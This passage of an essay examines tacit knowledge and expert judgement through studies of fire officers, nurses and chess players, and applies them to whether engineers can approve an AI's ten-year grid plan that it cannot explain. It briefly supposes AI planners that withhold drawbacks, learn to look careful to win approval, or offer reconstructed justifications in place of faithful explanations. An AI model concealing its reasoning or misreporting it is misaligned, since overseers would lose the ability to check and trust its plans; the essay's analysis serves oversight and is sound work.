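| The knowledge lies in a community | How close is too close in the street | Working conventions that a team of AI agents has built up | Membership |
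| The holder does not wish to tell | A laser builder with rivals | A planner that earns less reward when it discloses a drawback | Incentives |

A skill may resist explanation because its holder has **no access** to the knowledge behind it. Collins, who touch-types, tried to write out the letters in keyboard order without looking and found he didn't know where they were, though anyone looking at the keyboard could have told him. The network in the table learns because a trainer reinforces whichever sounds come closest to the right ones, and it cannot report which connections turned "cat" into a sound. But its developers can read the strength of every connection, even if they can't yet interpret the numbers. This obstacle affects self-reports, and it supports at most the claim that the skill "cannot yet" be explained.

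**Missing concepts.** The listener may lack the concepts needed to follow an explanation. Teaching someone enough mathematics to use the rules for differential equations could take years, so this reason usually supports the claim that an explanation would take too much time and effort. It would support the stronger claim, that no human could follow, if some of an AI's concepts were impossible to teach to humans, but one listener's confusion is poor evidence of that.

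A skill may resist explanation because it has **no short description**. The warehouseman can't list his stock, but he walks straight to any part he is asked for. His employer could replace him with numbered racks and a catalogue if that were worth the money. The 50,000 corrections also look like a practical obstacle, since an engineer who spent five minutes on each would need about two working years. The obstacle could also be logical. Mathematicians can prove that most long strings of digits have no description much shorter than themselves. If something similar held for a plan, a short explanation would be logically impossible, but a long one could still be given.

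A skill may resist explanation because words are the wrong medium for it. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2000) describes physicists in Glasgow trying to repeat a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal hung from a greased thread. With too much grease the crystal wobbled, and with too little the thread stuck and slipped. There are no words for the exact amount. The Glasgow team learned to judge it by eye while working beside a Russian visitor, who sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Similarly, an AI can draw a box around a crack that it would struggle to describe. This reason alone supports none of the four meanings of "cannot", because pictures count as articulation and an overseer can judge a step with a trained eye.

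The Glasgow physicists also came to believe the Russian result long before they could reproduce it. They had seen how carefully the Russians worked, and they stayed confident through months of failure, even after the visitor admitted he had been wrong about the quality of the crystal he had left them. They got a comparable figure in June 1999. Until then, they had trusted the Russians without an explanation or a result they could rely on. Extending this kind of trust to an AI whose training rewards it for winning approval would be risky, because the training might also teach it to look careful.

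**Community knowledge.** The overseer may have community knowledge that the AI lacks. Local engineers, for example, may know from living in a village how long people will put up with a blackout before they stop forgiving the operator. In *Large language models and scientific discourse*, Collins and Thorne draw a similar comparison between language models and gravitational-wave physicists, who had explained how they chose to ignore a fringe paper. The AI would have the advantage with conventions that had developed among AI agents, because people could read the agents' messages but could not join their community in the ordinary way. Collins's own account supports the claim that community knowledge cannot yet be explained, but gives no date by which it could be.

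**Unwillingness.** If the holder could explain but won't, none of the four meanings applies. For a machine, "does not wish" may mean only that training has made disclosure unlikely. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, thinks secrets deserve more attention than Collins gave them, because they show how unclear the line between tacit and explicit is. They also matter to an overseer for a more practical reason, since Collins observes that all kinds of tacit knowledge look the same to the person who lacks them. If the grid AI says only that it can't put its reasons for closing the substation into words, any row of the table could apply. It would make sense to test for unwillingness first, by rewarding disclosure and seeing whether an explanation turns up. If none does, that is some evidence that no explanation exists, but not proof.

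### A perfumer and a storm

A perfumer smells a blend on a paper strip and says it contains vetiver, an oil from the roots of a grass. If asked how she knows, she may only be able to say that it smells of vetiver. Nearly every reason in the table seems to apply. She can't observe how her nose and brain identify the oil. Words like "earthy" and "woody" also describe many other materials, and they mean less to someone without her training. Some of her vocabulary is trade jargon, and her employer may want the formula kept secret.

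More than one of the six reasons can apply to the same case, so they are more useful as a list of things to try than as a classification. A listener could smell pure vetiver and then the blend. A colleague could test the perfumer on mixtures whose contents only the colleague knew. A chemist could separate the blend into its compounds and look for those typical of vetiver oil, which would come close to a certificate. None of this would help much if the perfumer had said that the scent was right for a particular brand, because that judgement depends on what customers and other perfumers will make of it.

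The weather model is a cleaner case. It divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and calculates, a few minutes at a time, how air, heat and moisture move between them. Suppose it forecasts that a storm will turn north on Thursday and hit a port. Meteorologists can inspect any number in the calculation, they chose the equations, and the quantities are ones they already use. Nobody is hiding anything. Only the length of the calculation stands in the way. (A model that had learned from past weather instead might also use quantities that no meteorologist would recognise.)

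But more time, the remedy in the table, doesn't remove the obstacle, because someone could check all the arithmetic and still not know why the storm turned north. Meteorologists need a summary that includes what made it turn. Such a summary often exists. For example, an area of high pressure may block the storm's way east. Forecasters can test this by weakening the high pressure in the model and running it again. If the storm still turns north, the summary was wrong.

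In other cases no single feature decides the outcome. Tiny changes to the starting conditions send the storm north in thirty runs and south in twenty, and the best short statement is that the port has a 60% chance of being hit, which is a prediction without reasons. The harbour master can still act on it, because forecasters have compared thousands of earlier forecasts with the weather that followed. If the case for closing the substation were like this, with the benefit spread over many small interactions, the engineers would have no short reason to examine and no record of earlier ten-year plans to rely on.

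## Dreyfus on expert skill without rules

Ryle thought that someone could always explain, at least in principle, why a skilled person succeeds. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician there, were much less hopeful, because they held that experts normally follow no rules, even unconsciously. If they are right, an expert who is asked for their rules usually has none to report, even with a perfect memory and plenty of practice at talking about their work.

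### From the speedometer to the seat of the pants

The Dreyfus brothers divided how people learn a skill into five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. In *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, Stuart Dreyfus (2004) follows a car driver through all of them.

A novice driver learns features that take no experience to recognise, such as the speedometer reading, and rules for acting on them, such as changing into second gear at ten miles an hour. A driver who obeys this rule on a hill or with a heavy load will stall. An advanced beginner has heard enough engines to recognise when one is racing or straining, and changes up or down accordingly. The instructor has to teach those sounds through examples because a list of features can't convey them.

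A competent driver notices far more than she can deal with, so she has to choose what matters. On a curved motorway exit, she focuses on her speed and stops thinking about gears. She considers the road surface and how much of a hurry she is in, concludes she is going too fast, and decides whether to ease off the accelerator or brake. Nobody could give her a rule for choosing what to attend to, so she feels responsible for the result. Dreyfus thinks learners need this emotional involvement to progress beyond competence.

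A proficient driver who comes to a curve in the rain feels in the seat of her pants that she is going too fast, but she still has to decide what to do about it. An expert takes her foot off the accelerator and presses the brake by the right amount without deciding to.

Dreyfus's explanation is that, with enough experience, the brain divides situations that once looked alike into smaller groups, each with its own response. He quotes an estimate that an expert chess player can distinguish roughly 100,000 types of position, though elsewhere the Dreyfus brothers put the figure for a master at 50,000. On this account, a learner moves from rules to particular cases, which reverses the usual picture of people extracting rules from cases. In *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, a later version of the model, Rousse and Dreyfus complain that much of the research on skill stops before proficiency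 and so makes skilled action look more rational than it is.

### Expert systems and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck

The brothers used this account against expert systems, programs meant to match a human expert in a narrow field by applying explicit rules and facts. The builders, known as knowledge engineers, got many of the rules by interviewing experts. They programmed what an expert told them, ran the program, showed the expert its mistakes and asked what was missing. The guide *Interviewing for knowledge* recommends structured interviews that go from general questions to specific ones, partly to overcome problems with experts' subjective reports. *First generation expert systems* (1988) observes that builders often put too much faith in textbooks and in experts' own accounts of how they solved problems. Builders called the difficulty of getting rules from experts the knowledge acquisition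 bottleneck, because a computer could apply thousands of rules in moments once it had them.

Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder and promoter of expert systems, believed that experts followed rules they had stopped noticing, as people do with the steps for tying their shoes. In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus compare him to Socrates, who asked the prophet Euthyphro for a standard of piety and received only examples. When Feigenbaum suggested a rule to an expert, the expert would agree, then add that anyone who saw enough patients or rocks would find that it wasn't true. Feigenbaum complained that knowledge then threatened to become "ten thousand special cases". The brothers replied that expertise consists of those special cases. They argued that experts pressed for rules recall the ones they learned as beginners, so a program that applies those rules very fast will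 beat a beginner but never an expert.

One of their examples is a checkers program that Arthur Samuel, then at IBM, began in 1947 using rules he had elicited from masters. After 35 years of work, Samuel judged it could beat any amateur and give better players a good contest. It once defeated a state champion, who then beat it in six games by mail. Samuel thought the masters didn't know enough about their own mental processes, but the brothers thought there were no such rules to know.

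Other expert systems did much better. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes R1, a program that checked orders for Digital Equipment Corporation computers, added missing parts and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. The first prototype had about 750 rules and made many mistakes. After more than 50 person-years of further work, R1 had about 3,500 rules and could configure over 97% of orders for the company's VAX-11 machines, more consistently than the staff who had done the job before. About half of the added rules refined the program's existing knowledge, and most of the others covered new machines or tasks, such as laying out cables.

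R1's developers collected reports of its errors and assigned people to find the right information and change the program. They therefore discovered much of the knowledge missing from the first version later, after the program made mistakes. This suggests that the knowledge was hard to articulate but not impossible. However, R1 is a favourable case because engineers had designed the computers and could find out how the parts fitted together, whereas a nurse who sees a patient getting worse is judging something nobody designed.

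Pride, another project that Bobrow and colleagues describe, is closer to an overseer's work. It was built at Xerox to help engineers design the rollers and belts that move paper through a copier. Its developers found that some engineers produced plausible designs but couldn't work out whether these met the requirements, while others mainly analysed their colleagues' designs. Pride could check a design against explicit constraints, such as that one roller had to be at least 1.2 times as wide as the roller driving it. In one test, it found flaws in a design, helped locate their source and proposed a design without them. The constraints were a good check on a design even if the engineer had produced it by feel.

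Explicit rules don't guarantee a satisfying explanation, though. MYCIN, a medical expert system, linked symptoms to diseases by rules but had no model of how diseases cause symptoms. It could faithfully explain a conclusion by listing the rules it had applied, but a doctor who doubted one of them would have had to look elsewhere for the reason behind it.

### Polanyi's paradox and learning from examples

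In 2014, the economist David Autor called the difficulty of automating work that people can do but cannot describe "Polanyi's paradox". Programmers have to state every step of a task to write a conventional program for it. Computers had therefore replaced people mainly in routine work, such as clerical tasks and repetitive production, and less in work that needed judgement, persuasion or dexterity. Many of the routine jobs paid middling wages, so Autor used the paradox to help explain why employment was growing at the top and bottom of the pay scale and shrinking in the middle.

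Neural networks offered a way round the paradox, because their developers don't have to state the steps. They supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the network's connections until its outputs fit the examples. Machines can now recognise faces, Polanyi's best-known case of tacit knowledge. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one.

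Developers made much more progress on recognising faces once they stopped trying to write the rules down, which is evidence for the Dreyfus brothers' view of rules. It shows that a system can acquire such a skill without anyone having stated its rules, so it is wrong to infer that no machine can have a skill if nobody can state the rules. It doesn't prove that human experts have no unconscious rules.

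The brothers had partly accepted this before most of these successes. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) thought that neural networks fitted their account of skill, and saw no theoretical reason why a network could not become an expert at chess. But they were pessimistic about general intelligence, arguing that a network would have to share the brain's size, structure and socialisation to generalise from its examples as people do. Networks now hold conversations and write software without a human brain or upbringing, so this requirement was too strict.

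Their worry about generalisation was still a good one. They retold a legend about an army that trained a network to spot tanks hidden among trees. It did well, even on photographs held back from training, but failed completely on a new set. Someone then noticed that the original pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. The brothers also pointed out that tens of thousands of examples don't fix all of a network's connection strengths, so two networks can agree on every training case and disagree on a new one. Two grid planners might likewise fit thirty years of load data equally well but disagree about closing the substation, the decision the engineers would most want explained.

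The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues that, after the field's success with tacit skills, developers rely too heavily on training networks from examples, even for tasks that people already have explicit theories for. He cites researchers who had a network learn to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples when they could have given it the puzzle's simple rules, and companies that turn their written procedures into data so that a machine can relearn them. A system that builds its own representations from raw data may share few concepts with the people who have to question its decisions. For instance, a commercially approved melanoma detector could mistake a harmless mole for cancer because of a surgeon's pen marks beside it.

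If Kambhampati is right, some AI plans are hard to explain because of how developers built the system, regardless of whether the skill can be put into words. Engineers have equations for the flow of power through a grid, and a planner that used them explicitly could show that part of its work. This wouldn't help with the parts of a plan that nobody has a theory for. Kambhampati accepts that insisting on explicit knowledge was fruitless for tasks like recognising faces.

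### Whether experts think while they act

The Dreyfus brothers' best evidence that experts act without deliberating is their speed. Strong chess players can play at five to ten seconds a move without playing much worse. In an experiment by Stuart Dreyfus, the international master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard about once a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This is impressive, but the experiment involved only one player, and he was stronger than his opponent. We also can't tell how much the adding weakened his play without comparing these games with ones in which he had no sums to do.

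Fast play also doesn't show whether thinking would have helped. In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) gave players five minutes to consider a position and compared the first move they proposed with their final choice. The better players proposed better first moves, as the Dreyfus brothers would expect. But in complex positions, players at every level tended to improve on their first idea. Another experiment, on players' intuitive choices, found a clear advantage for the first move that came to mind. Raab and colleagues repeated it with slightly lower-rated experts and did not find a clear advantage. So even if intuition is reliable for the best players, it may be less reliable for those just below them.

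Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) defend an older reply by Stuart Dreyfus to evidence of this kind. He argues that a chess position contains everything relevant to the game, so a player can judge an imagined future position as intuitively as the one on the board. People in most other fields can't picture the future so completely, so looking ahead may help them less. He also argues that calculation can't be crucial even in chess, since strong masters play at expert level with only ten seconds a move. Their fast play shows that intuition is enough for expert play, but deliberation can still improve it, as Moxley and colleagues found. His point about other fields is stronger, and it means that results from chess can't be assumed to apply to a ten-year plan for a power grid.

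The philosopher Barbara Montero, a former professional ballet dancer, rejects the idea that thinking generally spoils expert performance. She objects that the experiments that seem to support it often make people attend to things they would normally ignore, such as which side of the foot last touched a football. With Cory Evans, she has also argued that a chess player's intuitive moves are rational because the player can justify them. This is a good reply to the claim that intuitive moves have no reasons behind them, but the ability to justify a move afterwards doesn't show that the justification produced it. The psychologist Fernand Gobet finds both sides too extreme and thinks that chess skill combines intuition with deliberate search.

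The philosopher John McDowell, who debated the matter with Hubert Dreyfus, agreed that experts often act without deliberating but denied that their actions are therefore free of concepts. Someone who catches a frisbee may have no concept for each movement of her arm, but she knows that she is catching it and can say so if asked. On this view, skilled agents can give reasons for their actions, though those reasons may be too coarse for an overseer. "I was catching it" explains the movement of the arm without dividing it into steps that anyone could check. Similarly, an AI might explain the substation closure only by saying that it was making the grid more reliable.

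In their 1992 paper, the brothers claimed that an expert's later experience changes the brain in ways that nobody can describe at any level more abstract than its physiology. This claim would support premise 3 as well as premise 1. If it were true, an outside observer could state the rules no better than the expert could. But the brothers had little evidence for it, and they admitted that the rival view, that experts unconsciously use a theory of their field to solve problems, was "not provably mistaken".

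Gobet and Chassy (2009), in *Expertise and Intuition*, propose a middle position in which experts recognise familiar patterns stored in memory. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, note that this theory, like the Dreyfus brothers', predicts that experts grasp a situation as a whole. They tested the prediction by having 63 players, some of them world class, evaluate chess problems. Because both theories predict this ability, evidence for it can't settle whether it has parts that an observer could describe.

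### Approving a reconstruction

If the Dreyfus brothers are right about how experts choose, their example of a ballistics witness shows what happens when someone asks an expert for reasons. The witness has seen thousands of bullets and the barrels that fired them, and has no doubt that this bullet came from this gun. A jury would ignore him if he said only that, so he describes marks on the metal and argues from them to the gun. The brothers say that he is no expert at this kind of argument. They complain that courts come to favour witnesses who testify convincingly, and they would rather people judged him by his record.

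The witness has given a justification but not a faithful explanation. Jurors who accept it have approved an argument about marks, which may be sound, but not the recognition that made him certain. They still have good reason to ask for the argument, since a witness can be certain and wrong, and another examiner can check the marks. His record would help them only if someone had tested him on bullets from known guns.

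The brothers thought that experts should also question their intuition. When experts have time, they reflect on whether they are seeing the situation the right way, look for other ways of seeing it and consult colleagues who disagree, a practice the brothers called deliberative rationality. An overseer could ask an AI for something similar, for example the best case for keeping the substation open. This could expose a mistake in the plan without anyone having to recover the rules behind it.

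It is less clear that the brothers' account applies to long plans. They accepted that experts reason step by step in unfamiliar situations, and no human planner has reorganised enough national grids to do it intuitively. An AI that had practised on millions of simulated grids might have the necessary experience. If it did, and had also learned to write explanations that engineers approve, it would be in a similar position to the ballistics witness.

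The engineers could still approve the closure if the stated reasons were enough to justify it, whatever had led the AI to propose it. But the reasons given for a ten-year plan will almost always leave something out. Engineers who approve a colleague's plan often assume that the colleague has considered what the report doesn't mention. If the AI's reasons are a reconstruction, finding them sound gives the engineers no grounds for assuming the same of the AI. It also gives them little reason to expect that the AI's next plan will follow from the same reasons.

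## How experienced decision-makers choose, and what interviews recover

The Dreyfus brothers drew much of their evidence from chess and driving. In the 1980s, other researchers began studying how experts make decisions at work, often with little time, poor information and a lot to lose. Their field, naturalistic decision-making, took shape at a meeting of 30 researchers in 1989. As Kahneman and Klein explain in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), one of its main aims is to identify the cues that experts rely on, including those they find hard to put into words. Because the researchers try to describe these cues, their work bears on premise 3 as well as premise 1.

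### Fire officers who didn't think they were deciding

In 1985, the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues began studying how fire officers choose between options when they have only seconds. They guessed that officers would have time to compare only two options, and thought this hypothesis was radical. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 incidents that had tested them.

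The researchers divided these incidents into 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else. The officers rarely felt they had faced a choice at these moments. Interviewers had to ask what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggest the alternatives themselves. In 127 cases (81%), the officer had recognised a familiar kind of situation and done what it called for. In 11 cases, the officer had to invent a course of action. Officers consciously compared options in only 18 cases (just under 12%). They estimated that they made 78% of the decisions in less than a minute.

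Eight of the 18 comparisons came from a single fire at an oil pumping station. The chiefs of several small-town fire departments faced flames more than 50 feet high, with no water on the site and a wind chill of minus 40. None of them had seen anything like it. They argued about what to do, and took the third day off to plan. "Our heads were like stone," the commander said. The fire burned for a week, and the chiefs got it under control largely because they called in consultants who had fought such fires and could see at once what was needed. The chiefs had both more time and less relevant experience than the other officers, so we can't tell from this case which made them deliberate.

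The 81% figure depends on the researchers' coding, and they didn't measure whether independent coders would have agreed, because a single incident took between three and seven hours to code. The figure also depends on what officers remembered of their own thinking, and an officer who dismissed an alternative in half a second might not remember doing so. However, the interviewers asked for comparisons and rules first, and looked for another description only when the officer couldn't give one, which makes it less likely that they suggested the answer to the officers. Klein and colleagues treated the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for their model, and didn't set out to judge whether the decisions were correct.

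If the finding is even roughly right, an overseer's natural question of why an AI chose one option over another will often have no faithful answer. An engineer who asks why the AI chose to close one substation and not another assumes that it compared them. An AI that chose as the fire officers did would not have compared them, although it might be able to do so when asked.

### From recognising a fire to acting on it

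Klein and colleagues called their account the recognition-primed decision model. One of their incidents, ten years old by the time of the interview, illustrates most of the model. A captain led a crew with a hose into the ground floor of a house that was giving off smoke. He was in charge on that floor but not in overall command.

The process starts with cues. The captain saw flames shooting up in the next room and took them for the source of an ordinary house fire. According to the model, experts who recognise a situation as typical know what they can achieve, which cues to watch, what should happen next and what people normally do. The captain's goal was to put the fire out. The normal action was to aim the hose at the flames, and he expected the water to cool the room.

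The water made no difference to the heat, even when the captain backed off and tried again. He usually left the ear flaps of his mask open, so he could feel how hot the room was and hear that the fire was strangely quiet. He had no idea what was wrong, but he ordered his men out. He stayed behind to look for a man he believed was missing, and jumped out of a window as the floor of the next room collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement below them.

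The captain attributed his decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues inferred that he had reacted to a mismatch between heat, noise and the effect of water, which normally go together in a house fire. This is a good justification for leaving, and someone who has never fought a fire can follow it. It is harder to know whether it faithfully explains how he decided. The captain described the heat and the quiet a decade later, when he already knew about the basement, and the researchers were the ones who connected those cues to his decision.

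The model's last steps are mental simulation and adjustment. When the typical action looks doubtful, experts imagine carrying it out. They go ahead if they foresee no problem, change the action if they find one they can fix, and otherwise move on to the next most typical action. Another officer had to secure a semi-conscious woman who was hanging face down from the supports of a road sign on a highway overpass. The standard harness fastens at the front. He imagined turning her over to put it on and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. Fastening it from behind would strain her back. A second standard device, a strap, had the same drawbacks, and he couldn't think of a simple enough way to adapt it. He had been thinking for less than a minute when he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder, which can go on from behind.

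The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, so the woman slipped through it, and a crew on a ladder below caught her. The officer realised only afterwards that he could have used a rope. Klein and MacGregor (1988) accept in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* that the process lets people act reasonably in many situations but doesn't guarantee the best result. An expert who takes the first option that seems to work may never think of a better one, so an overseer with more than a minute to spare has good reason to ask about alternatives.

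The officer could still report his mental simulation, and parts of it were easy to check. Anyone could see that the harness fastened at the front and that the woman was face down.

An expert's expectations may be even more useful to an overseer. At a fire in a plastics factory, an officer expected the smoke to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the hoses were reaching the source. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was deeper inside the building. Someone without training could have made that check with a watch. He then went up to the roof, which his men had reported as spongy, and ordered them off it. Klein and colleagues thought that the feel of a spongy roof couldn't be described, so the officer could only have demonstrated this second cue. Inexperienced people think every roof feels spongy, and they learn the difference by walking on sound roofs and weak ones.

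The engineers could ask the grid AI for expectations of the first sort. The substation doesn't close until year three, so the AI could say what they should see on the network in the first two years if its picture of the grid is right.

### Asking about one incident

Builders of expert systems often asked experts for rules and got answers that didn't hold up. In the critical decision method, which grew out of the fire research, the interviewer asks instead about one event that the expert remembers. Klein and MacGregor recommend a recent incident in which experience mattered, ideally one that a less experienced person would have handled badly. The expert tells the story from beginning to end, mostly without interruption. The two then put the events on a timeline, often with a map, and go through them again.

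The interviewer asks what the expert could see, hear or smell, and what they expected to happen, at each point where their view of the situation changed. For each decision, the interviewer asks what else someone might have done, what would have happened if the expert had done nothing, and where a novice would have gone wrong. Klein and colleagues never simply asked officers why they had acted, because psychologists had found that people often guess wrongly about the causes of their own behaviour.

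In one interview, an officer described sending a hose crew in through the front of a burning house. He seemed to be following the textbook rule of attacking a fire at its source. The interviewers pointed out that the crew could have gone round the back and broken windows, which might have been faster. The officer had never considered this, but he knew that water from the back would have driven the fire further into the house. He added that attacking from the back might be right if the house was empty or not worth saving, or if the fire threatened the buildings next door.

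The officer easily justified his choice over an alternative that had played no part in his decision. His answer did not faithfully explain how he chose, because he had not compared options. But it would have been enough for a superior who had to decide which way to send the hose.

### What the nurses had noticed

The best-known use of the method comes from neonatal intensive care, where some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. In a 1993 study, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed such nurses. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, the nurses could not at first describe how they made these judgements, but the researchers identified a range of cues and patterns by asking about particular babies. Some of these had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs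 of infection in adults. Crandall and Gamblian confirmed the findings with nurses from another hospital and based a training programme for new nurses on them.

This counts against the Dreyfus brothers' view that experts pressed for their rules fall back on the ones they learned as beginners. The nurses can't have been reciting their textbooks if the cues weren't in any. They may have made up plausible cues on the spot, but then nurses at a second hospital would have been less likely to agree. Their agreement doesn't prove that the cues predict infection, which would require comparing the cues with what happened to the babies.

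A later study, *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995), identified the cues and described more exactly what the books left out. Militello interviewed 19 nurses about necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease that kills between 20% and 40% of the babies who develop it. The nursing texts included the common signs, but often in a single list that did not separate early signs from late ones, and most concentrated on the abdomen and paid little attention to the rest of the baby. Such a list is not much help, because almost any early sign has a harmless explanation when it occurs alone. Experienced nurses looked for combinations of signs and judged each sign against that baby's history. Militello reconstructed roughly the following scheme from the interviews.

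| What the nurse sees | What the nurse does |
|---|---|
| One or two early bowel signs, such as a growing waistline, vomiting or hidden blood in the stool | Begins to suspect the disease and watches for more signs |
| Two or more early bowel signs together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, unstable temperature or more pauses in breathing | Usually tells a doctor or senior nurse, so that feeding can stop while a doctor examines the baby |
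| Any late bowel sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, no bowel sounds or visible blood in the stool | Calls a doctor immediately |

A new nurse could use this table, and an overseer could use it to question a nurse's decision. But one of the infection signs Militello lists is "look of the baby". The interviews established that nurses pay attention to it but did not break it down further, so a beginner would still need someone to point out babies who have the look.

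Militello did not test the scheme on new patients. She was surprised to find few differences between the nurses with about ten years in intensive care and those with about two, and suggested that two years may be enough to learn how to assess this disease. But the interviews may have recovered only what both groups knew, and missed what the more experienced nurses had learned in their extra eight years. The less experienced group had only five nurses, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

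Researchers still use the method. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) describes interviews about how nurses recognise sepsis. The interviews supplied realistic scenarios for training students.

### How much experts leave out

Teaching a procedure should be easier than describing a judgement, as the nurses had to, because the teacher can go through the steps in order. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes how researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers then interviewed the same experts about the operation using cognitive task analysis, the family of techniques that includes the critical decision method. The difference between the lessons and the interviews gives a measure of what the experts left out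 when teaching.

Yates, Feldon and Clark estimate in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills* that experts usually leave out about 70% of their decisions when they describe how they do a complex task. At that rate, a surgeon who makes twenty decisions during an operation would mention about six.

The 70% figure measures what experts fail to say unprompted. Researchers can count a decision as missing only if they have a fuller list to compare the description with, and someone had to put that list into words. The figure is therefore closer to evidence that the missing 70% can be expressed than to proof that it can't. It excludes anything that no interview could recover, so it can't be used to estimate how much of that there is.

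Feldon and Stowe note in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* that experts' unaided explanations contain significant inaccuracies as well as omissions. They add that courses based on these interviews consistently teach better than experts' own explanations. However, the courses in earlier comparisons differed in design as well as in the source of their content, so the better results may not be due entirely to the knowledge the interviews recovered.

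For premise 1, this means that experts can state much more than they volunteer if someone asks good questions about particular cases, so an overseer shouldn't treat the first explanation as the limit of what is available. The questioning takes time. The fire researchers usually sent two interviewers for about two hours, then spent roughly five hours coding the incident, and got about five decisions from it. That is nearly two hours of work per decision. At the same rate, a grid plan with 1,000 decisions would take about 1,800 hours, or a year of one person's time. This is a lot for a software project, but little for an operator about to spend ten years rebuilding a national grid.

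### When intuition deserves trust

An interviewer can recover the cues behind a judgement and find that they are poor predictors. For example, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After watching and interviewing a candidate, he felt sure he could tell how well the man would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

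He went on to spend much of his career studying errors of intuition, while Klein spent much of his admiring experts. When the two compared their views over several years, they expected to disagree but mostly didn't. They concluded that intuition can be skilled only if it meets two conditions:

1. The environment is regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things people can identify and what happens next.
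2. The person has had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through prolonged practice with feedback that is rapid and clear.

Firefighting and nursing meet both conditions reasonably well. A building that is about to collapse probably gives some sign, and the officer soon finds out whether it did. Picking individual shares fails the first condition, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that predicted its performance. Long-term political forecasting fails it too. Kahneman and Klein cite a study by Philip Tetlock in which highly educated specialists were no better at such forecasting than people who read newspapers. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that decision-making expertise exists but develops only under conditions that researchers can specify.

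Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions usually came true. A grid planner could make the same mistake. If it forecasts falling demand in a district and the operator closes the substation there, factories that need a strong supply may go elsewhere, and demand will fall as predicted.

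Confidence is no substitute for the two conditions. People's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, regardless of its quality, so weak, repetitive evidence can make them very sure. They usually don't know where an intuition came from, and a skilled one feels the same as a lucky guess. Experts are particularly at risk of overconfidence when they move from a task they have mastered to a similar one they haven't. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and think it is typical of experts.

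Kahneman and Klein say that valid cues must be "specifiable, at least in principle", even if the expert doesn't know what they are. This bears directly on premise 3, because if they're right, someone other than the expert could always name what a skilled intuition responds to. But they treat the claim as part of what it means to recognise something and don't argue for it separately. Specifiable cues could also be useless to an overseer, as the 50,000 small corrections in a load forecast would be.

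### A ten-year plan carried out once

Forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand meets both conditions. Demand follows the weather and the day of the week, and the forecaster learns within a day how wrong the forecast was. An AI that had practiced on thirty years of records could have real skill, whether or not it could explain how it made its forecasts.

The ten-year plan is different because, although the physics of power flow won't change, the plan also depends on fuel prices, elections and where people choose to live, which look more like Tetlock's political events than like a house fire. The feedback is even worse, since it arrives once, after a decade, mixed up with the effects of everything else that has happened, and nobody will see what the grid would have been like if the substation had stayed open. The AI's skill at daily forecasts doesn't make up for this, and someone who trusts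 the plan because of that skill may be misled by fractionated expertise.

A machine can get around these conditions in two ways that people can't. First, it can find and consistently use cues too weak for people to notice. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between clinicians and statistical formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas did better in 63, the clinicians in 8, and the rest showed no difference. But even the winning formulas were often wrong, and building one takes many similar cases with known outcomes, which we don't have for ten-year national plans. Second, an AI could practise on millions of simulated grids with immediate feedback. But it would then learn the regularities of the simulator, which are only as good as the simulator's assumptions about fuel prices and voters.

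This weakens the argument against explanation-based approval, which relies on the example of an AI that knows the substation should close but can't say why. If the AI has never had a chance to learn how such plans turn out, it's more likely that it can't say why because it doesn't know. An overseer who then refuses the plan loses little. The argument is stronger for a plan built from many smaller judgements on which the AI has had plenty of feedback, such as how fast a type of transformer wears out. Even then, the AI's skill would be in the individual judgements, and someone would still have to give reasons for how the plan combines them.

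Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem, an exercise that needs no explanation from the planner. A team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster, and each member takes two minutes to write down why. The engineers could do this for the substation closure and ask the AI to respond to the reasons they wrote down.

They should also apply the two conditions to themselves. All of them would have left the substation alone, and some may feel strongly about it. They have years of feedback on what happens when a busy substation fails on a cold evening, but none on how a region fares in the ten years after one closes.

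## When others can state what the expert cannot

Premise 3 is that if someone can't state what they know, nobody else can state it in checkable steps. The interviews with nurses and fire officers are some evidence against this, but those experts still gave most of the description themselves once someone asked good questions. Cases where experts' own accounts are wrong or incomplete, and someone else gives a better one, are a harder test of the premise.

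### Wrong reasons, sincerely given

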